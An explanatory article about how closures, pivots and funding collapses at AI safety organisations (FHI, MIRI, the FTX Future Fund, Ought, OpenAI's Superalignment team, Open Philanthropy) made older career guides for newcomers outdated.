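# How closures and changes of direction at AI safety institutions made older career guides obsolete

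## The guides and the institutions they recommended

A career guide for AI safety is a public document that explains to newcomers how to enter the field, where people try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes through accident or misuse. Researchers, employers and careers advisers have all written such guides. Most combine general advice (what to study, whether to take a doctorate, how to test one's own aptitude) with entries, which are the names of places to work, study or ask for money.

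Six organisations matter most to the history of these guides. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known for mathematical research on making smarter-than-human AI safe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that used mathematics, philosophy and social science to study large questions about humanity's prospects. The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund for improving humanity's long-term prospects. The charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched it in February 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future Fund*. Open Philanthropy was a much larger and older grantmaker, and for years a main source of money for AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, including to individuals who wanted time to study or do independent research.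 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that publishes career advice and coaches people who want their work to do a lot of good. Its name refers to the number of hours in a typical career.

The Future Fund collapsed with FTX in November 2022, MIRI began to turn away from technical research in 2023, and FHI closed in 2024. Guides that recommended institutions like these to newcomers stayed online.

### Technical alignment and policy work

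The main guides prepare readers for technical alignment, research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. In *AI Safety researcher career review*, Todd (2021) framed the central question as how to design powerful AI systems that do what people want without unintended consequences.

This research can be empirical or theoretical. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, empirical researchers experiment on existing systems, for instance to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that nobody has built yet. Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* gives a theoretical example. In it, designers give an AI a goal concerning carbon atoms, and the AI at first treats atoms as the basic units of physics. It later learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its old "carbon recogniser" may now find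 no carbon anywhere. The question is how to design the system so that it matches the old concept to atoms with six protons and keeps its goal.

Policy work, which concerns what governments and companies should do about AI, is a different occupation, and a person can do it without being able to train a neural network. The guides mostly kept the two apart. *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) covered only the technical side, and 80,000 Hours pointed readers interested in policy and strategy to another guide. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) began by warning readers that technical work might not suit them. He listed governance, forecasting, security and grant-making among the alternatives, and thought great work in one of those was probably better than mediocre technical research.

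The entry requirements differ accordingly. Rogers-Smith's rough test for engineers, taken from the AI company DeepMind, was whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Someone who has spent a year reaching that level has skills that a policy employer may welcome but does not require. Moving from technical research into governance is feasible, and 80,000 Hours mentions it as a fallback, but it is a change of career plan for someone who came to do research.

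### A small field without a degree of its own

The field was tiny when the first of these guides appeared. Replying to readers' comments on *MIRI research guide* in 2014, Soares explained that MIRI could not pursue several approaches at once because "there are currently only three of us". GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each and identified only a couple of other new organisations working on the same problem, although Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research grants. The following spring, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) estimated total funding for the research at well under $10 million a year.

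The field grew after that but stayed small. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people did technical work on existential risks from AI in 2022, but the estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% confidence range from 76 to 536 full-time equivalents. Rogers-Smith wrote in the same year that "there aren't that many jobs in alignment at the moment". He knew of only one employer, the Alignment Research Center, for junior theoretical researchers who carry out other people's projects, one of the roles he described.

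By then, Todd wrote, plenty of funding was available for talented researchers, and the field mostly lacked people able to use it. 80,000 Hours said jobs were hard to get because there were too few managers, and Rogers-Smith found that mentors were scarce too. This combination helps explain why a list of names was valuable. In a field of a few hundred people, there were few to ask for a grant or a place, and a newcomer who knew who they were could hope to get one.

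There was no standard qualification to guide newcomers either. Leike advised doctoral students to take a PhD in machine learning, statistics or a related subject, build expertise in it, and move to safety in perhaps the last year or two. Todd also thought a machine learning PhD was the usual first step, yet none of the three people he profiled had entered the field with one. Catherine Olsson had started a doctorate on computational models of human vision before she decided to work on safety and joined OpenAI. Daniel Ziegler left his doctorate in machine learning, prepared for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. Chris Olah had not finished an undergraduate degree. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours told readers to study safety on their own because there were probably no university courses on it yet. Some courses now exist, though they came too late for most of the people who relied on the guides.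 Harvard (2025) scheduled a weekly course for that autumn, and Stanford lists CS120, which covers the technical problems of safe and aligned AI.

There was no degree programme, so people often entered the field through personal contact. Soares described two usual routes to a research post at MIRI: attending a workshop and getting to know the staff, or solving an open problem from an online research forum and posting the result there. An outsider would be unlikely to guess either. Individual coaching helped some people, but by Todd's account 80,000 Hours had advised a little over 100 on this path, while a web page could reach anyone.

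The guides' readers were mostly students and people in related professions. In the comments on Rogers-Smith's guide, an early undergraduate wrote that it would have been useful a year earlier, and another reader was thinking of leaving an unfinished chemistry degree for alignment work. For such readers, a guide's recommendation could determine where they applied and sometimes what they gave up to do so. One commenter said the guide seemed to have become the "go to post" for people looking for guidance, and objected that Rogers-Smith had called OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic safe bets as employers. The commenter thought it very bad to tell newcomers to trust the companies leading the race to build more capable AI. AI Safety Fundamentals, a set of introductory courses, later reissued the guide with minor updates by Adam Jones.

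### Employers, funders and programmes

Each entry in a guide names an employer, a funder or a programme. An entry for an employer is useful only if the employer has an open post, at a level the reader can reach, in the kind of work the guide describes. Todd recommended ten organisations and briefly described each one. All the descriptions end with a pointer to current vacancies, except those of FHI and of AI Safety Support, an organisation that advised newcomers. At DeepMind and OpenAI he recommended only particular teams, such as safety and policy, so these entries could be useless to a reader if those teams had no vacancies, even while the company was hiring hundreds of people.

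A guide's university recommendations depend on individual researchers. Leike listed nineteen research groups where readers might seek an internship or a doctoral place, and named a researcher for ten of them, such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley. An applicant needs that person to still be at the university, still be interested in the subject and be willing to take another student. Neither MIRI nor FHI is on Leike's list, though he recommended MIRIx workshops to readers who had one nearby.

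A funder is useful to a reader only if it has money, accepts applications from strangers, and pays for what the applicant wants to do, soon enough to help. Rogers-Smith sent readers first to the Long-Term Future Fund, where an application took one or two hours and a grant could cover months of private study, a tutor or a better laptop. His list of funders does not include the FTX Future Fund, which was then about four months old. An individual grant often comes before any job in the field. A reader may leave paid work expecting one, so the reliability of the money matters as much to that reader as the amount.

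Programmes include courses, fellowships and workshops, and recommending one helps the reader only if it has a future intake with places available. Soares warned that MIRI's workshops had limited capacity and were often far apart. Rogers-Smith recommended a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, after its deadline had passed, and could add only that there might be future cohorts. Even a programme that runs every year can be hard to get into. The syllabus recommended Google's year-long AI residency but noted that most applicants had a better chance of getting into a top graduate school.

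The guides recommended some institutions for more than one purpose. Redwood Research was an employer and also ran a bootcamp. Attending a MIRI workshop was a way to be noticed for a job there, so a reader who could not get into one also lost one of the two routes to employment at MIRI.

### The main guides, 2014 to 2023

The guides that newcomers were most likely to meet appeared in this order:

- November 2014: MIRI published Nate Soares's research guide, for students and professionals who hoped to become MIRI researchers or to catch up with its work. It set out textbooks and papers in a sensible order of study; MIRI (2014) announced it as the replacement for an older course list by Louie Helm and promised regular updates.
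- December 2015: 80,000 Hours brought out its first career review of the subject. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) explains that many of the people it coached wanted to do such research.
- August 2016: Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, wrote the syllabus for 80,000 Hours with help from several colleagues. He meant it for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science who were planning their degrees, and for people from other disciplines who were thinking of a move.
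- November 2021: Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours posted the organisation's later career review to the Effective Altruism Forum, to help readers judge whether they could get a job at a leading safety research centre. The version that survives must be later than its date, because Todd recommends a guide that did not appear until the following June.
- June 2022: that guide was Charlie Rogers-Smith's, a long step-by-step text for people who already accepted the case for alignment work and wanted to know how to begin.
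- 2023: 80,000 Hours published a new and much fuller career review for people with a quantitative background. Its author was apparently Benjamin Hilton, since he claims as his own an estimate from the organisation's profile of AI risk, which Hilton wrote.

The guides borrowed from one another. Rogers-Smith acknowledged copying material from Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and other researchers, and 80,000 Hours says its 2023 review is based largely on Rogers-Smith's guide. Borrowing was sensible, because few people knew enough to write such a guide from scratch. But it makes agreement between two guides on where to apply weaker evidence than it looks, because the second author may have relied on the first. Todd's review, Rogers-Smith's guide and the 2023 review all list MIRI as a place to do alignment research, and a reader could easily have taken that for three independent endorsements.

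The guides also differ in how closely they tie the reader to a particular employer. Helm's old list had covered subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant. Soares explained under *MIRI research guide* that for its successor he chose only what a reader needed to understand MIRI's active research. At first this left out any general AI textbook. One commenter, who said he was trying to build a general AI in his spare time, found that absurd. He argued that a theory of safety developed without knowing how real programs cut corners would be useless to the people writing them. Soares replied that Claude Shannon had not needed the game-playing tricks of his day to describe, in 1950, how a machine could in principle play perfect chess. He argued that MIRI was at that stage with safety and that practical knowledge would matter later. He eventually added a standard AI textbook.

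The dispute over research strategy also mattered to anyone planning several years of study. Leike's reading list covered statistics, machine learning and game theory, which would be useful in many jobs inside and outside AI safety. Beyond basic logic and probability, much of Soares's list prepared students for problems that MIRI had defined and few others worked on. Soares hoped readers would also use it to work on open problems at other institutions, but how many could do so depended on whether those institutions wanted that kind of research.

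## What it means for a recommendation to stop working

An entry in a career guide can go wrong in five ways, only one of which requires an institution to shut down. Some of these faults take a minute to correct, while others require the guide's author to review the whole field.

### Five ways for an entry to fail

A recommendation most plainly stops working when the institution closes, as FHI and the FTX Future Fund did. The staff may do similar work elsewhere and the website may stay up for years as an archive, but nobody is left to read applications. The author has to remove the entry from the guide and, if possible, find a replacement.

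An institution can also survive without hiring anyone, as FHI did during Oxford's hiring freeze, and a funder can refuse new applications while still paying old grants. From outside, a hiring freeze is hard to distinguish from a month without vacancies. An entry stops working if the freeze lasts longer than a reader can reasonably wait, but not because of an ordinary gap between hiring rounds. Since a freeze may end, a guide might keep the entry with a warning.

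In a pivot, the institution changes its main work, as MIRI did when it turned away from technical research. It may still be hiring, but for jobs the guide's readers have not trained for. The author then has to rewrite the description and decide whether the entry still belongs in a guide for those readers.

A programme lapses when it stops running, whether or not its organiser still exists. Several training programmes that newcomers could join in 2022 have lapsed. When an entry covered both jobs and a bootcamp, as Redwood Research's did, one part can become outdated while the other remains useful.

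Finally, a name or web address can change while the function behind it continues. This may briefly confuse a reader, but the job, money or training is still there, so the recommendation still works and the entry only needs a correction.

You cannot tell from an organisation's name on a list which of these things has happened to it. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours still filed its articles under a set of "top-recommended organisations" that included FHI, with 14 articles, and Open Philanthropy, with 21. FHI had closed by then, while Open Philanthropy was still giving money away under a name it had adopted four months earlier. These were archive labels, not advice to apply, but a newcomer could not have told from them which of the two organisations still existed.

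### Dead links

Automated link checks are a poor way to find outdated entries in a guide, because a page can stay online after the jobs it advertises are gone. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new safety team and invited people to join it. In September 2026 the page was still online and still advertised posts for research engineers and research scientists. It did not mention that OpenAI had dissolved the team more than two years earlier. OpenAI seems to have edited the page after the launch. Two days after the launch, *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (Crouse, 2023) reported that the team also wanted a research manager, but the page no longer lists that post.

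The opposite can happen when an organisation moves its website. If a guide links to a grant page at the funder's old address, the link fails, but a reader who searches for the funder can still find the form and apply. A link checker would flag this harmless fault but not the Superalignment page.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. This affected anyone still using the funding advice in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. Three of the guide's six funding sources were Open Philanthropy programmes: a scholarship for undergraduates, early-career funding for people who wanted to improve the long-term future, and a fellowship for doctoral students in technical AI safety.

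In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, described its mission as unchanged. The main change was that it wanted to advise more donors, so it turned its programme areas into funds that they could support. It had developed as the partner of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and had helped the couple give away over $4 billion. It directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 by the time of the announcement.

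Applicants instead need to know whether the funder still gives money to people like them. A funder can keep its mission and still end a particular programme, so the application page is better evidence than the announcement. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* funds graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration for people in any country and at any career stage. Applications are open until further notice, and the funder aims to review them within six weeks. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each, with a budget, a CV and any university transcripts. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began to assess applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and has similar grants of its own. Coefficient Giving expected this arrangement to last several weeks and kept the final decision.

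This appears to be the early-career funding on Rogers-Smith's list under a broader title. Coefficient Giving's past recipients include Cecil Abungu, who received a grant in early 2020 to move from constitutional law into AI governance research and another in late 2021 for a doctorate at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy made both grants years before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Another recipient, Alexandra Souly, made the kind of career change that the 2022 guide encouraged. Her grant allowed her to leave her job as a software engineer at Microsoft and take a master's degree in machine learning, and she went on to test AI models at the UK AI Security Institute.

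A reader who followed this entry in 2026 would have found an unfamiliar name and then a working application form, so the entry needed only a new name and link. The undergraduate scholarship and the doctoral fellowship would each have needed a separate check, because a funder can continue one programme and drop another, or merge the two. The career development programme has absorbed the Open Philanthropy Biosecurity Scholarship, so a guide that recommends the scholarship names something that no longer exists separately, but the people it was meant for can still apply for the money.

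### Ought and Elicit

Ought was a nonprofit that did alignment research and hoped to use machine learning to help people reason well. It developed Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. In September 2023 it made Elicit a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, and most of its staff moved there.

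According to Ought (2023), an independent board decided to sell. Its members, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, had no conflict of interest in the new company. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and used an independent valuation of the intellectual property. Ought received a stake in Elicit and expected its own operations to be "minimal for the next few years", but it might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors.

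Someone who arrived at Ought's website with an older guide would have learned all this from the board's statement. Ought had not closed, but it had more or less stopped being an employer. The obvious next step was to apply to Elicit, which had just raised $9 million and had most of the same people. In its announcement, Elicit described its mission in the same terms as Ought's, to scale up good reasoning, and said that more than 200,000 researchers a month used its software to find papers and extract information from them.

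For an engineer who wanted to build tools for reasoning, Elicit offered much the same work as before. Someone who wanted to do alignment research at a nonprofit could not assume that, because a company with investors has to sell a product, and this is likely to influence which research it pays for. Replacing "Ought" with "Elicit" in the guide would have applied an endorsement of a nonprofit to a company. The entry needed a new recommendation based on a look at Elicit itself, even if that recommendation turned out to be just as warm.

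A contractor later criticised the spin-off on behalf of Ought's donors in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, a June 2026 post written after several weeks of mapping the field's organisations for MATS, a research training programme. The post repeats the charge that OpenAI was the largest theft in human history, and adds that Ought had followed the same model two years earlier. Elicit had raised $22 million in early 2025 at a valuation of $100 million. The contractor called it "a for-profit built on research that a non-profit's donors paid for" and wondered how those donors felt.

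Austin Chen replied that the donors were probably pleased. After going through Ought's tax filings with the help of the AI model Claude, he estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million as a nonprofit. It had then sold its shares in Elicit for $8 million in cash. An independent board could now spend that money on Ought's mission, and Chen believed it had recently given around $1 million to Lightcone, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, for projects that use AI to improve how people form beliefs. He expected the donors to value Elicit even more than the cash, since it helps researchers do better science. The contractor thanked him and added a note to the post pointing readers to his reply.

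Chen disclosed that he is a friend of Elicit's founders. His figures are approximate, and neither he nor the contractor quoted a donor. If the figures are roughly right, the most serious part of the complaint is wrong, because the charity recovered most of what it had spent and kept control of that money. Even if donors did well out of the sale, this would not have helped a newcomer looking for a job, because the post that a guide had recommended had disappeared. According to Chen, Ought had money to give by 2026, but one large gift to an established nonprofit is no sign that it would consider a stranger's application.

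### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, with a four-year goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, led the team with Jan Leike, who had written the 2016 syllabus for 80,000 Hours. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. It also encouraged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to move into the field, and the team probably looked like one of the best openings for a newcomer with the right skills.

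The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders resigned in the same week of May 2024, and Quartz reported that OpenAI had confirmed it had disbanded the team and that other research efforts would absorb its work. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI had put too little computing power into learning how to control very capable systems. Fortune (2024) reported that month that the company had never fulfilled its 20% promise. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, its president, replied that it was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

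People disagreed about whether the work would suffer. OpenAI presented the change as a closer integration of safety with the rest of its research. Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across the company. According to Axios, the companies saw a benefit in having safety work go on everywhere, while critics thought a dedicated team was more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. Whoever was right, a reader who had hoped to learn from particular people had lost the chance. The safety researchers who had left by August also included John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, and seven colleagues (Fortune, 2024).

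Meanwhile, staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic have grown roughly five- to tenfold since 2023, according to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*. Whether a guide's entry for OpenAI had failed therefore depends on what it recommended. If it recommended Superalignment, it needed replacing, because the team and its leaders had gone and the promised resources had apparently never arrived. If it recommended OpenAI more generally as a place to do safety research, as Rogers-Smith did in 2022, the end of one team called for a small edit at most. Rogers-Smith's description of the company as a safe bet did need reconsidering, because of Leike's criticisms rather than the team's closure.

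Even so, the reorganisation probably affected readers of the 2022 guide. When OpenAI set up Superalignment, it moved researchers and engineers there from its previous alignment team, the natural team to join for someone following Rogers-Smith's advice. Within two years after he wrote the guide, OpenAI had reorganised that work twice.

In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president. A month later, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team that judged whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin added the denial to the article and noted that it was undisputed that senior staff within existing teams were now responsible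 for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. Whether or not that counts as disbanding the team, an applicant needs to know which of those people are hiring, and for what.

### Judging an entry by what it promised

In all three cases, a recommendation still works if the reader has a real chance to apply for the kind of job, grant or training that the guide described, at the same institution or a clear successor. The test is a chance to apply because no guide could promise that a reader would be accepted. A new name or a broken link does not make the recommendation outdated, but the loss of that opportunity does, even if the link works and the institution is hiring. Whether the recommendation was wise is a separate question, since OpenAI may have an opening that a particular reader should not take.

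## A funder that failed: the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, with large contributions from three of his colleagues. At 20, Bankman-Fried had set out to make as much money as he could and give it all away. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it, call this "earning to give".

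The FTX Future Fund (2022) said in its launch announcement that it planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle give up to $1 billion that year. Its interests included the safe development of AI and the prevention of catastrophic pandemics. Other accounts applied these figures to more than one year. *Open Thread 214* (2022), on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, described the plan as $100 million to $1 billion every year. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, described it as $1 billion in total, given at a rate of $100 million a year.

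Even the lowest of these sums was more than ten times what 80,000 Hours thought the whole field of AI safety received in 2016.

### Applications and regranting

The fund took applications from the public for only three weeks, from 28 February to 21 March 2022. In an update that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that it had received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69, about 4%. Proposals that closely matched its main interests were funded much more often. The first reviewers gave a fifth of all applications at least six out of ten, but fewer than one in five of those were funded.

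The fund had hoped to hear from company founders outside its own circles, but most of the applications it liked came from effective altruists or people already working on the same problems. Reading the proposals took a lot of staff time, and the fund estimated its other activities achieved more than twice as much per hour. After the deadline, it said it had no plans to take applications again. Someone who had missed the date asked in the comments on the launch announcement whether they could still do anything.

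The fund was much keener on regranting, which meant giving chosen individuals budgets to make grants on its behalf. *The Future Fund's regranting program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) announced a first group of 21 regrantors, with budgets that would typically range from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By April there were more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as low as $100,000, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for them to spend in about six months.

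A regrantor who found a promising person or project sent the fund a recommendation. Staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants. By June more than half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budget and received more.

The fund's fast grantmaking could change a person's career. Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, had an offer from a law firm when a regrantor read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. The regrantor suggested that the fund pay him to work on biosecurity policy instead. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach turned down the firm's offer.

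Regrantors also supported people near the start of a career in AI safety. Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing power to do alignment research, and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for research on AI safety. University students got more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. A grant of up to $490,000 paid for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer programme for up to 100 students.

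Career guides encouraged newcomers to look for this kind of support, but once the public call closed, a newcomer who did not know a regrantor had no obvious way to ask for it. Any guide that told readers to apply to the Future Fund would have been out of date by 22 March, more than seven months before FTX failed.

### How much went to AI safety

By mid-June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and it expected to add about $25 million soon. Its figures for AI and for all subjects together were as follows:

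| How the fund found the project | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Fund's own staff | 25 | $73M | 1 | about $4M |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

The AI figures for staff are the total minus the other two rows, and all sums are rounded. AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Effective altruism projects received $34 million, and work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. The AI money was concentrated in a few places. One $5 million regrant to Ought, to build Elicit, probably made up almost half of the AI regranting total.

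The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future Fund* puts the fund's grants over its whole existence at around $100 million, less than the fund itself had reported by June. Changes to the public list of grants may explain part of the difference. One reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, was listed on the fund's website on 31 August but had since disappeared. The June figure is better evidence because the fund broke it down by subject and size, but it counts awards, and some of the money may never have reached the grantees.

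The fund's AI total grew over the summer. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a December 2022 article that draws on New York Times reporting, reports that the fund earmarked $30 million for AI safety. The fund's public grants up to the start of August suggest a similar figure, about $32 million. The article also reports that FTX and its executives had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million went to Anthropic, so the larger sum is a poor guide to the grant money researchers could hope for.

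### Resignation and bankruptcy

In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had also founded, relied heavily on a token issued by FTX. Within days FTX was in serious financial trouble.

The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants. They had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and warned that many committed grants would probably go unpaid. They gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity.

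Some accounts date the resignation to 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. A copy of the post is timestamped 02:04 on the 11th. That is probably universal time, in which case it would have been the evening of the 10th in Berkeley, where the fund had its address. Federal prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at Alameda. He denied it, but a jury convicted him in November 2023.

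Career guide writers could hardly have predicted this. In comments on the resignation post, people who had worked at Alameda in its first months described a bitter split in 2018, though they disagreed about how bad things had been. Another commenter said they had warned many colleagues about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, but that nobody they had talked to expected large-scale fraud. Most of these warnings had stayed private.

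One small public sign of trouble was a comment under the launch announcement. Someone at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the university had been unable to confirm the FTX Foundation's charitable status. A cautious author might have noticed, but a new foundation can easily be slow with its paperwork.

### What happened to the grantees

Some people had planned around money that never came. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* (2023) relays a Reuters report about a Cambridge doctoral student who had to drop out. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), the fund had announced grants of more than $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers at top universities. University projects accounted for over $13 million in total.

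People at AI organisations that had already received FTX money worried that they would have to give it back, according to anonymous comments reported in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*.

Other grantees were unsure whether they should keep the money even if nobody asked for it back. They had won their grants fairly, but the money might have come from customers who had now lost their savings. According to ABI, some tried to repay before anyone could order them to. The argument for repaying is that a customer who has lost a deposit has a stronger claim than someone who received a gift. But a grantee who had left a job and done the promised work might have no other income, and repaying could mean abandoning the work.

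### How clawback works

In a clawback, a bankrupt company's estate recovers money that the company paid out before the bankruptcy. This is meant to prevent people who were paid just before the collapse from doing much better than those who were still owed money.

After the company files for bankruptcy, its new managers review its past payments and identify those they may be able to recover. They can ask the recipients to return the money and sue those who refuse. Whatever they recover goes towards paying the company's creditors, who in this case included FTX's customers.

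The Deep Dive explained that FTX could seek the return of payments made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, a period that began on 13 August 2022, and that it had until 11 November 2024, two years after the filing, to bring its claims. Older grants were not necessarily safe, because US law also allows an estate to recover some payments from the two years before a bankruptcy. It can do so if the company was already insolvent and received nothing of similar value in return, and a grant meets the second condition because it is a gift.

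In an invented example, a software engineer wins a $60,000 grant from the Future Fund in July 2022 to leave her job and study alignment for a year. The fund pays her $30,000 on 1 September and promises to pay the rest in January. By 11 November she has spent $12,000 on rent and tuition and has $18,000 left.

The January payment will never come, so she has only half the income she planned on. The first payment arrived 71 days before the bankruptcy, within the 90-day period, so the estate could ask for all of it. To repay it, she would have to hand over the remaining $18,000 and take another $12,000 from her savings. She cannot safely spend what is left until she knows whether she must repay it. She may also wonder whether she should return the money even if she doesn't have to. A payment on 1 August would have fallen outside the 90 days, although the estate might still have tried to recover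 it as a gift.

In early February 2023 FTX told recipients of its payments to return the money by the end of the month. The notice did not directly mention the Future Fund or its grantees, and no grantee had yet received a formal demand. Some large charities later paid. Effective Ventures, the group that then included 80,000 Hours, agreed in late 2023 to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

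An individual who had heard nothing from the estate by November 2024 was probably safe. The estate had little reason to pursue someone like the engineer in the example, since legal fees could easily exceed $30,000, but she might not have known that for two years.

### The advice that money was plentiful

The clearest endorsements of the fund appeared in news posts rather than career guides. Astral Codex Ten described the fund's staff as "various great people who I trust". *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022), a newsletter, said that the fund's plans would put it on a similar level to Open Philanthropy and that readers could apply to become regrantors. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the fund included a link for applications. Forum staff added a warning to the entry on 10 November, and the entry now describes the fund in the past tense.

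Rogers-Smith had left the fund off his list, so its collapse did not invalidate any of his funding entries, but it weakened the general advice that newcomers were getting. Todd's assurance that talented researchers could find plenty of funding was about funders as a whole, and by mid-2022 the Future Fund was one of the best reasons to believe it.

Applying for a grant was still a good idea, because it could take so little time. But leaving a job in the expectation of getting one had become much riskier, because rejected applicants had fewer funders left to try, and people who had lost their FTX grants were now applying to the same ones.

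### Other funders become more selective

Open Philanthropy had no investments in FTX, but the collapse immediately led it to pause most new commitments in its longtermist work, which aimed to protect humanity's long-term future and included AI safety. It announced the pause on 10 November 2022. It expected FTX's former grantees to seek funding, and its own resources had fallen over the previous year, partly because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had dropped. It kept its existing calls for applications open but postponed assessing most applications. It still honoured its commitments and made some urgent grants, especially small ones.

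Commenters disagreed about how much of the lost money Open Philanthropy should replace. One argued that it should greatly increase its spending over the next year or so. Another replied that some of FTX's projects might never find another funder and that the weakest did not deserve one. This commenter preferred three-month grants to help people move on to something else.

A third commenter suggested asking the former Future Fund team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, and funding those first. The commenter argued that because the people and ideas were still there, each extra dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. This is a strong argument for rescuing the best projects, but it gives little support to replacing all of FTX's grants, since some had probably been mistakes.

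Open Philanthropy spent the next few weeks setting a new standard for its grants. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-related funders. For any two grants, they asked which they would make if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers and compared each tier's cost with what Open Philanthropy could spend each year and still make its money last for decades.

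On 30 January 2023 Open Philanthropy announced that about 40% of its own recent longtermist spending would have passed the new standard outright. Another 30% would have passed under some conditions, such as the grant taking little time to investigate. It gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have passed.

The percentages refer to dollars in grants that had already been approved, so they don't mean that 45% of applicants would now fail. A strong applicant might have noticed no change, while someone who would barely have won a grant in 2021 would probably now be turned down. Open Philanthropy expected its total longtermist funding to stay level or rise, and still encouraged people to apply if they were in doubt.

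Applicants found it hard to judge their chances because each tier referred to particular past grants and Open Philanthropy did not publish the ranking. Several organisations said they would be happy for Open Philanthropy to reveal their positions. Others thought readers would misinterpret a public list that staff had put together quickly for internal use.

Readers of Rogers-Smith's guide had more reason to care about the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was his first suggestion. The LTFF made about 250 grants in 2022, worth some $10 million in total. In August 2023, EA Funds (2023), which runs the fund, appealed for donations. It said gifts had declined over the previous year, and Open Philanthropy was replacing its direct support with a promise to match other people's donations.

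*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a survey from late 2023, cites an estimate by the fund manager Linchuan Zhang that the Long-Term Future Fund would be short by $450,000 a month over the next six months. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching. Zhang thought it was no longer very short of money for that period, though it could still have made good use of more.

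Some funders were growing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, gave roughly $18 million in 2022 and expected to give between $30 million and $42 million in 2023. Five new grantmakers also started that year. Four of them had committed a combined total of up to $9.7 million, though some of this came from existing donors. Together they replaced only a small part of what FTX had been expected to provide. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts that amount at several hundred million dollars a year across all the causes FTX supported.

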